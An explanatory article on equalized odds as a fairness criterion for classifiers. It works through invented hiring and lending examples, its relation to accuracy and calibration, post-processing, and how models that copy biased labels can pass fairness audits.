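# Equalized odds as a fairness criterion: its link to accuracy and its behaviour on biased labels

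## What equalized odds measures

Equalized odds is a fairness criterion for classifiers, which are computer models that sort cases into categories, such as job applicants to interview or reject. A classifier meets the criterion when it makes each kind of error at the same rate in every demographic group. Hardt, Price and Srebro named the criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), and researchers now apply it to models that inform decisions on hiring, credit, medical care and criminal justice.

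Equalized odds compares error rates, so its meaning depends on the record that defines an error. For example, a company might train a model to screen job applications, using several years of files in which managers marked each applicant as suitable or unsuitable. The model learns to predict the manager's mark. The company then tests it on files held back from training and counts an error wherever the prediction differs from the mark. If the managers undervalued women and the model rejects the same capable women they did, those rejections don't count as errors.

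### Counting errors in two groups

The manager's mark is the recorded label, written Y. The model learns to predict this label, and the company tests the model against it. An applicant marked suitable has a positive label (Y = 1), and one marked unsuitable has a negative label (Y = 0). Suppose the test files cover 200 men and 200 women, with the invented results shown in the tables below, called confusion tables.

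| Men | Model shortlists | Model rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as suitable | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Recorded as unsuitable | 20 | 80 | 100 |

| Women | Model shortlists | Model rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as suitable | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Recorded as unsuitable | 15 | 135 | 150 |

The recorded base rate is the share of a group whose label is positive, here 50% for men and 25% for women. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with a positive label whom the model predicts as positive. It is 80% for men (80 of 100) and 60% for women (30 of 50). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with a negative label whom the model predicts as positive. It is 20% for men and 10% for women.

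The two groups therefore differ by 20 percentage points in TPR and by 10 points in FPR. The equalized odds gap is the larger of these differences, 20 points. *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to the widely used Fairlearn software library, defines the gap this way. Some researchers prefer the average odds difference, which *FairBalance* (Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) defines as the mean of the two signed differences, here 15 points. Signed differences can cancel. If the women's FPR were 40% instead of 10%, the average would be zero, although the model would reject a larger share of suitable women than of suitable men and shortlist a larger share of unsuitable women than of unsuitable men. The equalized odds gap would still be 20 points, because it uses the size of the larger difference and ignores its sign.

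A gap of zero means that the model satisfies equalized odds. In the formal definition of Hardt and colleagues, the prediction Ŷ must be independent of the group A, conditional on the label Y. In other words, for a person whose recorded label one already knows, learning the person's group must reveal nothing further about what the model predicts. The example fails, since among applicants recorded as suitable the chance of a place on the shortlist is 80% for a man and 60% for a woman. With two groups and a yes-or-no label, the definition reduces to a pair of equations:

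Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 1 and y = 0.

Equalized odds requires groups to have equal true positive rates (y = 1) and equal false positive rates (y = 0). The definition also covers numerical scores. If a score is independent of group given the label, any single cut-off on that score gives a classifier that satisfies equalized odds.

### Neighbouring criteria

Equal opportunity is a weaker criterion that requires only equal TPR. Hardt and colleagues proposed it for cases where the positive label is the advantaged one, such as repaying a loan. People who would repay should have the same chance of getting the loan, regardless of how the model treats those who would default. The hiring model fails this criterion by 20 points. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), on software for human resources departments, gives a similar example, where a gap of 0.21 means that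 qualified women are less likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified men.

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions across groups, regardless of the labels. The hiring model shortlists 100 of 200 men (50%) and 45 of 200 women (22.5%), so it fails by 27.5 percentage points. This check needs no labels, which is a practical advantage. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, note that many legal and professional frameworks adopted demographic parity for this reason, while equalized odds requires reliable labels that are not always available.

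Suppose the company now adjusts the model until women, like men, have a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%. The model would shortlist 40 of the 50 women recorded as suitable and 30 of the 150 recorded as unsuitable, 70 in all. Equalized odds would hold exactly, but the model would shortlist 35% of women and 50% of men. The remaining 15-point gap comes entirely from the difference in recorded base rates, which equalized odds does not change. Whether the gap is a concern depends on whether the managers' marks were right.

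Calibration requires scores to match the observed rate of positive labels in each group. For example, about 70% of the people who receive a score of 70% should turn out to have a positive label. This requirement can conflict with equalized odds. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with 1,000 women and 1,500 men on parole, of whom 500 women and 1,000 men fail. The algorithm's false positive and false negative rates are both 40% in each group, so equalized odds holds. But when it predicts that someone will succeed, it is wrong for 40% of the women and 57% of the men, so a parole board would have reason to trust that prediction less for men. A model cannot equalize both its error rates and the reliability of its predictions across groups unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. This conflict lay behind the dispute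 over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants.

The term "positive" can also be misleading in this example. Berk and colleagues use it for failure on parole, because that is what the algorithm is designed to detect. A false positive therefore harms the person being assessed, whereas in hiring a false negative denies someone a job.

A classifier can satisfy equalized odds and still have high error rates. In a mortgage example from Bargh and colleagues, 2,000 of 6,000 established workers and 200 of 2,000 young workers repay on time. In both groups, the classifier selects 30% of those who repay and 30% of those who do not. It satisfies both equalized odds and demographic parity, but it is no more accurate than selecting 30% of applicants at random. Bargh and colleagues show that when base rates differ, a classifier can satisfy both criteria only if it selects people who repay and people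 who do not at the same rate.

### Origins

Hardt and colleagues proposed their criterion to remedy two faults in demographic parity that Cynthia Dwork and others had raised earlier. The first is that a company can accept the same percentage of each group but choose carefully from only one, taking qualified applicants from that group and unqualified applicants from the other. This can happen without malice when the company has little training data on one of the groups. *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, adds that the carelessly chosen group will perform worse on the job and so acquire a poor track record.

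Their other objection is that, where base rates differ, demographic parity rules out even a model that predicts every label correctly. In the hiring example, such a model would shortlist 50% of men and 25% of women. Hardt and colleagues wrote that a perfect predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory as it represents the actual outcome". Equalized odds always permits a perfect predictor, and critics later called metrics of this kind "bias preserving" for that reason. Hardt and colleagues' argument is persuasive when the label is the actual outcome, such as the defaults in the 2016 paper's study of FICO credit scores, but much weaker when the label is a manager's opinion.

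Other researchers arrived at the same idea under different names. Working at the same time, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) called unequal error rates "disparate mistreatment" in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*. Their term also covers differences in overall error and in the share of positive or negative predictions that are wrong. Berk and colleagues used "conditional procedure accuracy equality", meaning equal accuracy among people with the same actual outcome. The textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan uses "separation".

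The mathematics is older than any of these names. In *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) traced it to American research on educational and employment tests after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Nancy Cole proposed equal TPR in 1973, and Petersen and Novick described the full criterion in 1976 but did not recommend it. Robert Thorndike had already raised the problem with labels in 1971, when he objected that discussions of test fairness had assumed the measure of later success, such as college grades, to be "a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure".

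### The recorded label and the true outcome

Thorndike's objection requires distinguishing the recorded label from the true outcome, Y′, which is the quality the decision should depend on, such as being qualified or being ill. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, observed that much earlier work had not made clear whether definitions of fairness should use the recorded label or the true outcome. They chose the recorded label because researchers present these definitions as computable tests, and the true outcome is usually impossible to measure.

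Using Y in place of Y′ is harmless if the two agree. Friedler and colleagues, in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016), named the assumption that they do agree "what you see is what you get". Yeom and Tschantz argue that equalized odds is a suitable test for someone who makes this assumption and wants to keep a model from producing larger disparities than the true outcomes justify.

The assumption would fail if, for example, 30 of the 135 women whom the model rejected and the managers marked as unsuitable were in fact suitable. If every other mark were correct, there would be 80 suitable women, of whom the model shortlisted 30. Its TPR for women, measured against the true outcome, would be 37.5% rather than the 60% in the company's test. The difference from men would be 42.5 points, more than double the 20 that the company would report, yet the two confusion tables would stay the same.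 The managers' errors in this example are a case of label bias, which is a difference between recorded label and true outcome that falls more heavily on one group.

Researchers can measure such an effect only where they have correct labels for comparison. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests models that trace the outlines of objects in images, after deliberately corrupting some of the training outlines. On one set of images, raising the level of corruption from 50% to 75% appeared to shrink the performance gap between groups from 11.4% to 10.0% when the researchers measured it against the corrupted outlines. Against the clean outlines, the gap grew from 5.5% to 17.0%. The experiments measured performance by the overlap between outlines, so the figures do not carry over to equalized odds, but equalized odds can mislead for the same reason when models are judged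 against faulty labels.

Recorded labels depart from true outcomes in several ways, and three matter most here.

The label may record a biased human judgement, as in the hiring case. Zafar and colleagues recognized this limit from the start and recommended their criterion for settings where one can establish the right answer, such as whether a pedestrian stopped by police was carrying a weapon. They considered it hard to use in recruiting and loan approval, where past decisions may reflect prejudice and nobody can tell which were correct. It can still be used in lending when the label records an event, such as whether a borrower repaid, rather than a lender's opinion about whom to approve.

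The label may also be a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the true outcome. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) give as examples managers' reviews in place of job performance, the cost of care in place of medical need, and re-arrest in place of reoffending. People disagree about which labels are proxies. Yu and colleagues restricted their experiments to data with "truth as labels", and they counted records of whether a person reoffended within two years as such data. Yeom and Tschantz treat recorded reoffending as a proxy because it leaves out reoffenders who were never caught, and they cite evidence that police arrest Black Americans at a higher rate than white Americans for the same crime.

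Selective labels exist only for people who received a certain decision. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant commits another offence while awaiting trial only if it releases that defendant. Analysts may fill in the missing labels wrongly. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that a group's TPR computed from filled-in labels equals its real TPR multiplied by the ratio of real positives to labelled positives in the group. When this ratio differs between groups, a model with equal real TPRs can appear unequal, and vice versa.

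These problems can occur together. An employer that uses performance reviews as its label has them only for people it hired, treats them as a stand-in for performance, and relies on the judgement of the managers who wrote them.

### Warnings in the 2016 paper

In their conclusions, Hardt and colleagues advise readers to choose reliable target variables (the labels that a model learns to predict) and caution that the measurement of these variables may itself be "unreliable or biased". They call for scrutiny by people who know the field. They also write that meeting the criterion does not conclusively prove that a model is fair, nor does failing it prove that the model is unfair. They intended the criterion as a way to find and measure concerns that deserve further investigation.

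Even if every label were correct, equalized odds would be limited because it uses only three pieces of information about each person: the label, the group and the prediction. Hardt and colleagues described two lenders whose data agree on all three. One lender's best score combines an applicant's financial record with a feature that only tracks group membership, such as the language spoken at home. The other lender's best score is income alone, which affects repayment directly and happens to differ between groups. Many people would object to scoring applicants by their language but accept scoring them by their income, yet both scores violate equalized odds to exactly the same degree. An investigator can't distinguish the lenders using these three pieces of information alone, and has to find out what the features mean and how they influence the outcome.

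Later guidance repeats the warning about labels. Fairlearn says that where the data contain historical biases, the original labels "may hold little value". The textbook chapter *Classification* states that satisfying the criterion with an inadequate target variable "does no good", but adds that the same objection applies to training a model on that variable. It suggests that if people cannot agree on an adequate target, it may be best to stop using such models for the task. The chapter is right that the problem starts with the target variable, but this is of little help to an auditor, who has to catch what the developers missed while computing equalized odds from the same labels they used.

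## Why the criterion is easier to meet as accuracy rises

Suppose the managers in the hiring example judged all 400 applicants correctly, so that every recorded label is right. A perfect predictor then has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0% for both men and women, so its equalized odds gap is zero. Demographic parity, by contrast, forces a model to make errors when base rates differ. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) restates a theorem that, under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in their base rates. That difference is 25 percentage points in the hiring example, so a model with equal selection rates must misjudge at least 12.5% of the men or at least 12.5% of the women.

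Hardt and colleagues claimed more generally that their criterion is "easier to achieve the more accurate the predictor" is. This holds for nearly perfect models, but for ordinary models the link between accuracy and ease of meeting the criterion is weak.

### How far accuracy limits the gap

Two groups and two labels divide a population into four cells, one of which holds the suitable women. Let p be a cell's share of the population, e the model's error rate within that cell, and ε the model's error rate overall. Then ε is the sum of p × e across the four cells. None of these terms is negative, so each is at most ε, and the error rate in any cell is at most ε / p.

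The difference in TPR between the groups equals the difference between the error rates of the two positive cells, and the difference in FPR equals that of the two negative cells. Neither difference can be larger than the larger error rate in the pair. It follows that

equalized odds gap ≤ ε / (population share of the smallest cell).

As the overall error falls to zero, so does the largest possible gap. But that maximum can be large even for a very accurate model. For example, a model with 2% error makes 200 mistakes on 10,000 people. If the smallest cell holds 5% of the population, it has 500 members. If all 200 mistakes fall in that cell, the model misclassifies 40% of its members and nobody in the matching cell of the other group, which is a gap of 40 percentage points.

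For many models the bound is too loose to be useful. The hiring model makes 75 errors among 400 applicants (18.75%), and its smallest cell, the 50 suitable women, makes up 12.5% of the applicants. This gives a bound of 150 points, although no gap can exceed 100. For the bound to guarantee a gap of 5 points or less, the model could make at most two errors.

Accuracy and the gap can rise together. Suppose the company improves the model for men only, to a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%. Errors fall from 75 to 55 and accuracy rises from 81.25% to 86.25%, but the gap grows from 20 points to 30. Higher accuracy narrows the gap only if enough of the improvement comes from fewer errors in the group that the model predicts worst.

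Small cells also make the gap hard to measure. With 50 suitable women in the test files, a TPR of 60% has a standard error of about 7 points. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) bounds how much a model's equalized odds gap can change between its training data and new data, and this bound also depends on the size of the smallest cell. A model that meets the criterion in training may therefore fail it in use, particularly if one group has few positive labels.

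### Equal error rates without equal accuracy

As the mortgage example showed, a model can satisfy the criterion without being accurate. A constant predictor is the extreme case. If the company rejects all 400 applicants, the gap is zero and the model classifies 62.5% of them correctly, because 250 are unsuitable, but it finds none of the suitable ones.

Nor does the criterion guarantee that a model is equally accurate for each group. A group's accuracy is a weighted average of the share of positives and the share of negatives that the model gets right, with the base rate π as the weight:

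accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR).

Suppose a model has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 in two groups. If half of the first group is positive, the model is 80% accurate for that group. If 30% of the second group is positive, its accuracy there is 76%, because that group has more negatives and the model is worse at recognizing them. The two accuracies would match only if the base rates were equal or the model were equally accurate on positives and negatives. Hardt and colleagues wrote that equalized odds "enforces that the accuracy is equally high in all demographics". This is correct among people with the same label, but not for a group as a whole.

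Zhao and colleagues prove the weaker guarantee that, if equalized odds holds, the overall error in each group is at most the sum of the false negative and false positive rates, here 10% plus 30%. Their training method keeps this sum small while aligning the groups' error rates. On a data set with imbalanced labels or groups, it was the only method they tested that produced equal accuracy, which it did by giving up some overall accuracy.

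### Adjusting a model after training

Hardt and colleagues also showed how to make an existing model satisfy the criterion without retraining it. Their method, called post-processing, changes only how a decision-maker converts scores into decisions. Setting it up requires a sample with scores, groups and labels, but applying it to a person requires only their score and group.

The first step is to draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve for each group, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. Each cut-off on the score gives one point on the curve. A strict cut-off gives a point near the bottom left, where the model selects almost nobody, and a lenient one gives a point near the top right. Random guessing gives the diagonal, and the curve comes closer to the top left corner the better the score separates positives from negatives.

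Next, the method finds every combination of FPR and TPR that the decision-maker can achieve for each group. A single cut-off gives a point on the group's curve. Choosing at random between two cut-offs can give any point on the straight line between their points on the curve. Randomization therefore makes the whole region between the diagonal and the curve achievable, plus any area above the curve but below a straight line joining two of its points.

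Equalized odds requires all groups to be at the same point, so the method considers only the area where their regions overlap. It picks the point in this area with the lowest expected loss, given the relative weight of false positives and false negatives, then sets the cut-offs that bring each group to that point. One group may need a single cut-off, while another needs two. With two cut-offs, people who score above the higher one always receive a positive decision, people below the lower one never do, and those in between receive one with a fixed probability.

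The method also works when a model gives only yes-or-no answers, as in the hiring example. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best point that both groups can share under the company's model is a TPR of 62.5% and an FPR of 15.6%. To reach it, the company keeps a randomly chosen 78% of the men the model shortlisted and drops the rest. It keeps all the women the model shortlisted and adds a randomly chosen 6.25% of the women the model rejected.

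| | TPR | FPR | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, original model | 80% | 20% | 40 |
| Men, after adjustment | 62.5% | 15.6% | 53 |
| Women, original model | 60% | 10% | 35 |
| Women, after adjustment | 62.5% | 15.6% | 42 |

The gap falls from 20 points to zero, and accuracy falls from 81.25% to about 76%. Errors increase in both groups. The lottery adds about ten women to the shortlist, only one of whom is likely to be suitable, and removes 17 or 18 suitable men. With the underlying scores, the company could usually do better by dropping the lowest-scoring men and adding the highest-scoring women.

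The worst-predicted group limits the TPR that all groups can share, because the common point must lie within every group's region. At any given FPR, the highest shared TPR is the lowest of the values on the groups' curves. If the score is less informative about women at that FPR, the company has to discard some of its information about men. The limiting group can change with the FPR, as in the hiring example, where the curves for men and women cross.

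Hardt and colleagues proved that this simple method is close to the best available if the original scores are close to the best possible predictions. Retraining could not then produce a much better classifier that satisfies equalized odds. But even the Bayes optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error given the available features, can make many mistakes when those features leave the outcome uncertain, and it may make more of them in one group.

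### The incentive to predict every group well

Hardt and colleagues argued that equalized odds gives organizations a reason to improve their predictions for the worst-predicted group, because that group limits performance for everyone. They described this as moving the burden of uncertainty from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker, who, unlike an applicant, can invest in better features and more data.

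The effect can be large when the group is small. Suppose that 5% of a lender's customers belong to a minority, that half of each group would repay, and that the best available model is 80% accurate for the majority and 75% accurate for the minority. Without a fairness requirement, raising the minority's accuracy to 80% improves overall accuracy by only 0.25 percentage points, which may not justify the expense. Under equalized odds, the two groups must have equal accuracy because their base rates are equal, so neither group's accuracy can exceed 75% until predictions for the minority improve. The same improvement could then raise overall accuracy by as much as 5 percentage points.

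Hardt and colleagues did not test whether organizations respond this way. Post-processing lets a lender comply without collecting new data, and the lender will do so whenever the lost accuracy costs less than the research. Hardt and colleagues recommend post-processing only when investing in better features and data is no longer an option, but the criterion itself does not require this order. Some evidence suggests that such investment can help. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), which chose among models by a rule of "fairness without harm", found that adding random variation to training images improved both fairness and accuracy on several data sets, although the technique was not designed to reduce bias.

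Hardt and colleagues estimated the requirement's cost to a lender, using 301,536 credit scores from 2003. The label was whether a person fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months, and the groups were Asian, Black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic borrowers. They assumed that lending was profitable when at least 82% of borrowers at a given score would avoid default. The most profitable policy set each group's cut-off at the score where 82% of that group's borrowers with that score would avoid default.

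A single cut-off for all races earned the lender 99.3% of the maximum profit, compared with 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. But among applicants who would not have defaulted, Black applicants were much less likely to qualify under the single cut-off than white or Asian applicants.

Equalized odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity did because the scores predicted default best for white borrowers. Equal opportunity lets the lender use this extra accuracy to turn away more of the white applicants who would default, but equalized odds requires defaulters of every race to have the same chance of a loan. In this model, equalized odds also made lending more cautious, so non-defaulters in all groups found it slightly harder to borrow.

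The percentages illustrate the method and are not forecasts of any lender's losses. Hardt and colleagues chose default on any account as the label partly because a higher default rate makes the difference between the criteria easier to see. At the usual cut-off for prime loans, the default rate on any account was 18%, compared with about 2% on individual new loans.

### The conflict with calibration

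Better prediction also eases the conflict between equalized odds and calibration. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that the conflict exists for risk scores, and Alexandra Chouldechova proved a similar result for yes-or-no predictions. McNamara's *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions* (2019) gives a short proof that shows the source of the conflict.

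Under equalized odds, positives have the same average score in both groups, and so do negatives. A group's average score therefore depends only on how many positives it contains, and the difference between the groups' average scores is

(average score of positives − average score of negatives) × (difference in base rates).

Calibration requires each group's average score to equal its base rate, so these averages must differ by as much as the base rates do. Calibration and equalized odds can both hold only if the base rates are equal or the gap between the average scores of positives and negatives is one. That gap is one only when every positive scores 1 and every negative scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

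For yes-or-no decisions, the first bracket becomes TPR minus FPR. If the hiring model had a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% for everyone, the bracket would be 0.6, which gives the 15-point difference in selection rates found earlier (0.6 × 25). When an imperfect model satisfies equalized odds and predicts better than chance, the difference in selection rates is always smaller than the difference in the labels. McNamara calls this "partially equalized outcomes". As the model improves, the bracket approaches one and the difference in selection rates approaches the full 25 points in the labels, which a perfect model would reproduce.

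Chouldechova's version concerns how often a positive prediction is correct. With the same error rates, 80% of the shortlisted men would be suitable but only 57% of the shortlisted women, because a larger share of the women are unsuitable and could be shortlisted by mistake. If the TPR rose to 98% and the FPR fell to 2%, the figures would be 98% and 94%. With no errors, both would be 100%. The conflict therefore shrinks gradually as the model improves.

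McNamara also shows how the conflict arises in ordinary use. He trained a standard model on 7,214 records from Broward County, Florida, which the news organization ProPublica had gathered for its investigation of COMPAS. The recorded reoffending rate was 54.1% for African Americans and 39.9% for others, and the model's average predictions were close, at 55.2% and 40.7%. Among people with no recorded reoffence, the average predicted risk was 47.8% for African Americans and 36.2% for others. Among those with a recorded reoffence, it was 61.5% and 47.4%. Because the model was imperfect and matched each group's overall rate, it could not satisfy equalized odds.

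### Measured costs in accuracy

How much accuracy a model loses in practice when it has to meet equalized odds depends on the data, how strictly one applies the criterion, and how good the original model is. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, ran the largest comparison described here. They trained more than 11,000 models on six data sets, mostly drawn from US census surveys, and tested them for equalized odds. The models came from four standard learning algorithms, used alone or with five methods for improving fairness.

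Earlier studies had often found post-processing inferior to newer methods. Cruz and Hardt identified two flaws in these comparisons. Researchers required post-processing to equalize error rates across groups exactly but allowed rival methods a small gap, and they applied the methods to underlying models of different quality. To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt took each fairness-constrained model and reset its cut-offs for accuracy alone, a step they called "unprocessing". They could then compare the underlying models directly and adjust them to the same gap in error rates.

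On every data set, post-processing the most accurate model matched or beat all the alternatives at every size of gap. But accuracy alone did not produce a small gap. Before post-processing, the most accurate income model had a gap of 38 points across four racial groups, and of 16 points when the comparison included only Black and white people. The study covered tabular data, so its findings may not extend to images or text.

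Small tolerances can preserve much of the accuracy. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, exact equality required random decisions for some groups, but a tolerance of 5 points made them unnecessary. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, also used a tolerance of 5 points. They compared an unconstrained model with one adjusted for equalized odds alone and one that also had to satisfy demographic parity and predictive parity, which requires positive predictions to be equally reliable in every group. The table gives each model's averages over 50 runs, on COMPAS data with two groups and on census income data with five.

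| Data and constraint | Accuracy | TPR difference | FPR difference | Difference in reliability of positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, none | 68% | 27 points | 19 points | 7 points |
| COMPAS, equalized odds | 67% | 9 points | 4 points | 14 points |
| COMPAS, all three | 61% | 3 points | 5 points | 7 points |
| Income, none | 79% | 24 points | 9 points | 23 points |
| Income, equalized odds | 78% | 6 points | 6 points | 33 points |
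| Income, all three | 69% | 5 points | 3 points | 7 points |

Approximate equalized odds lowered accuracy by about one point on each data set, although the TPR difference on COMPAS remained above the target on average. The last column shows the conflict with calibration in real data, since the reliability of positive predictions differed more between groups as their error rates moved closer together. Requiring all three criteria lowered accuracy by 7 points on COMPAS and 10 on the income data. Much of this loss was unavoidable with the model's scores, because even an adjustment that Jiang and Dobriban optimized on the test data lowered accuracy by 6 and 10 points. The COMPAS results deserve less weight, as Cruz and Hardt left that data set out of their study because of known errors in how it was collected.

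Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, used reasoning similar to the ROC argument to calculate ceilings on the accuracy of any classifier. For each group, they estimated the largest difference between TPR and FPR that the features allow. Under exact equalized odds, the group with the smaller difference limits both groups. The estimated ceiling for COMPAS fell from 80.1% without a constraint to 69.5% under exact equalized odds, and to 72.3% with a tolerance of 5 points. For the Adult income data set, it fell only from 91.4% to 89.0%. Real models may not come near these ceilings, so a drop in the ceiling isn't a measured loss of accuracy. Jiang and Dobriban's unconstrained COMPAS model was 68% accurate, below the ceiling that Zhong and Tandon calculated for exact equalized odds.

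Enforcing equal opportunity, which constrains only the TPR, can leave a model's performance almost unchanged. In one experiment in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026), adding a fairness penalty during training cut the TPR difference from 12.7 points to 0.15, while the average cost of errors barely changed, from 0.0401 to 0.0399. With a second type of model, the average cost stayed nearly constant until the difference reached zero, then rose when the researchers increased the penalty further.

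Some of the accuracy loss that researchers attribute to fairness may come from weak models. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimated the lowest error any classifier could achieve at each level of demographic parity or equal opportunity, but did not test equalized odds. Existing methods for equal opportunity had higher error than this estimate on all three of their data sets. Many methods also had higher error than the lowest possible when no fairness constraint applied, so better training could have reduced their errors without making them less fair.

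A developer may also find a fairer model without losing accuracy by training several. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) found that models with similar accuracy often differed widely in their selection-rate gaps, the measure used for demographic parity. Equalized odds gaps may not vary as much, but a developer can check by computing them for each trained model.

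Average accuracy does not show which group an adjustment harms. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) examined eight methods for reducing bias on tabular data and found that, with all of them, selection rates, TPR and FPR fell for the privileged group and rose for the other. Depending on the method, the privileged group's TPR fell by a large amount in 25% to 62.5% of tasks. When the labels are correct, a lower TPR means that the model rejects a larger share of the qualified people in that group.

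## Why a model that copies biased labels passes the test

A model that reproduces the recorded labels exactly always satisfies equalized odds, even when those labels include the managers' mistakes. A model that classifies everyone correctly can fail an audit against the same labels.

### A copier and a correct model

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 are qualified. The managers judged everyone in group A correctly. In group B, they marked 200 of the qualified applicants as unqualified and made no other mistakes. The true base rate is 50% in both groups, but the recorded base rate is 50% for A and 30% for B.

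The company is choosing between two models. The copier accepts exactly the applicants whom the managers marked as qualified, and the correct model accepts exactly those who are qualified. The table compares each model's decisions with the managers' marks and with the true outcomes. An auditor can usually see only the marks.

| | Copier, against the marks | Copier, against the truth | Correct model, against the marks | Correct model, against the truth |
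|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| TPR, group A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TPR, group B | 100% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| FPR, group A | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FPR, group B | 0% | 0% | 28.6% | 0% |
| Equalized odds gap | 0 points | 40 points | 28.6 points | 0 points |

A model that copies the managers' marks accepts all 500 of group A's qualified applicants but only 300 of group B's 500. An audit that treats those marks as correct finds perfect accuracy and no gap in error rates between the groups. A correct model also accepts the 200 qualified applicants in group B whom the managers overlooked, and the audit counts all of them as false positives. Group B has 700 applicants marked as unqualified, so its recorded false positive rate is 28.6% (200 of 700), compared with 0% for group A.

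The audit also makes the wrong group look disadvantaged. A false positive in hiring benefits the applicant, so the correct model appears too lenient towards group B. The company could close the recorded gap only by rejecting qualified people in B or accepting unqualified people in A.

The correct model does better under equal opportunity. Measured on the records, this criterion covers only the people marked as qualified, which leaves out the 200 overlooked applicants. Both models accept everyone marked as qualified in both groups, so both pass, and the company has to choose between them on other grounds. If it chooses by recorded accuracy, it takes the copier, which scores 100% against the correct model's 90%.

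Demographic parity, which needs no labels, gives the right result in this case. The correct model passes because it accepts half of each group, while the copier fails because it accepts 50% of A and 30% of B. According to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), demographic parity is especially relevant to employment, credit and criminal justice, where reliable labels are hard to obtain, and equal opportunity is especially relevant to health care, where labels are likely to be reasonably accurate.

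Demographic parity gives the right answer here only because the groups are equally qualified. If only 300 of B's applicants were qualified, and the managers had marked every applicant in B correctly, the records would show the same totals. The copier would then be correct, but demographic parity would still reject it. The recorded labels, groups and predictions are identical in the two situations, so no calculation from these alone could distinguish them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that bias in historical data can therefore carry over into a model "with a false claim of fairness".

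### What an auditor could infer with outside information

An auditor who knows how many qualified people the managers overlooked, but not which ones, can still set limits on the true error rates. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, worked out these limits for arrest records that miss some offences. The same arithmetic applies to managers who miss some qualified applicants. If a group has P recorded positives, of whom the model accepts a, and the records miss m further positives, then

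a / (P + m) ≤ true TPR ≤ (a + m) / (P + m).

The lower limit applies if the model rejected everyone the managers overlooked, and the upper limit if it accepted them all.

For the correct model, a and P are both 300 in group B and m is 200, so the true TPR lies between 60% and 100%. The model accepted 200 people whom the managers marked as unqualified. The recorded confusion table is the same whether these are the 200 overlooked applicants, in which case the model made no errors, or 200 people who really are unqualified, in which case the true FPR is 40% and the model rejected every overlooked applicant.

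The copier's true TPR for group B has no such range. The copier accepted nobody marked as unqualified, so it must have rejected all 200 overlooked applicants, which makes that TPR 60%. A reliable estimate of how many people the managers overlooked would therefore be enough to show that the copier fails the test on true qualifications, but not that the correct model passes it.

Fogliato and colleagues also note that the recorded TPR exceeds the true TPR whenever the model accepts a smaller share of the overlooked positives than of the recorded ones. They think a model is unlikely to accept a larger share of the overlooked positives. The two shares would be equal if the managers' mistakes were random.

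### Random mistakes

A model can copy the biased labels only if the features reveal whom the managers overlooked. For example, the managers may have marked down every qualified member of group B who had taken a career break, and the application files may record career breaks. If the mistakes follow no pattern in the features, a model cannot copy them.

Suppose instead that every qualified member of group B has the same chance v of being wrongly marked unqualified, whatever their file contains. Let p be the group's true base rate, and let TPR and FPR be the model's true positive and false positive rates in the group, measured against the correct labels. Because the wrong marks are random, the people still marked qualified are a random sample of all the qualified people in the group, so the TPR measured against the recorded labels equals the true TPR.

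The people marked as unqualified are a mixture. Those who really are unqualified make up a share 1 − p of the group, and the model accepts them at the rate FPR. The overlooked applicants make up a share vp, and the model accepts them at the rate TPR. Dividing the number accepted by the number marked as unqualified gives

recorded FPR = [(1 − p) × FPR + vp × TPR] / [(1 − p) + vp].

*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2023) derives the equivalent relation for applicants' scores. Random mistakes of this kind distort the distribution of scores among applicants labelled unqualified but not among those labelled qualified.

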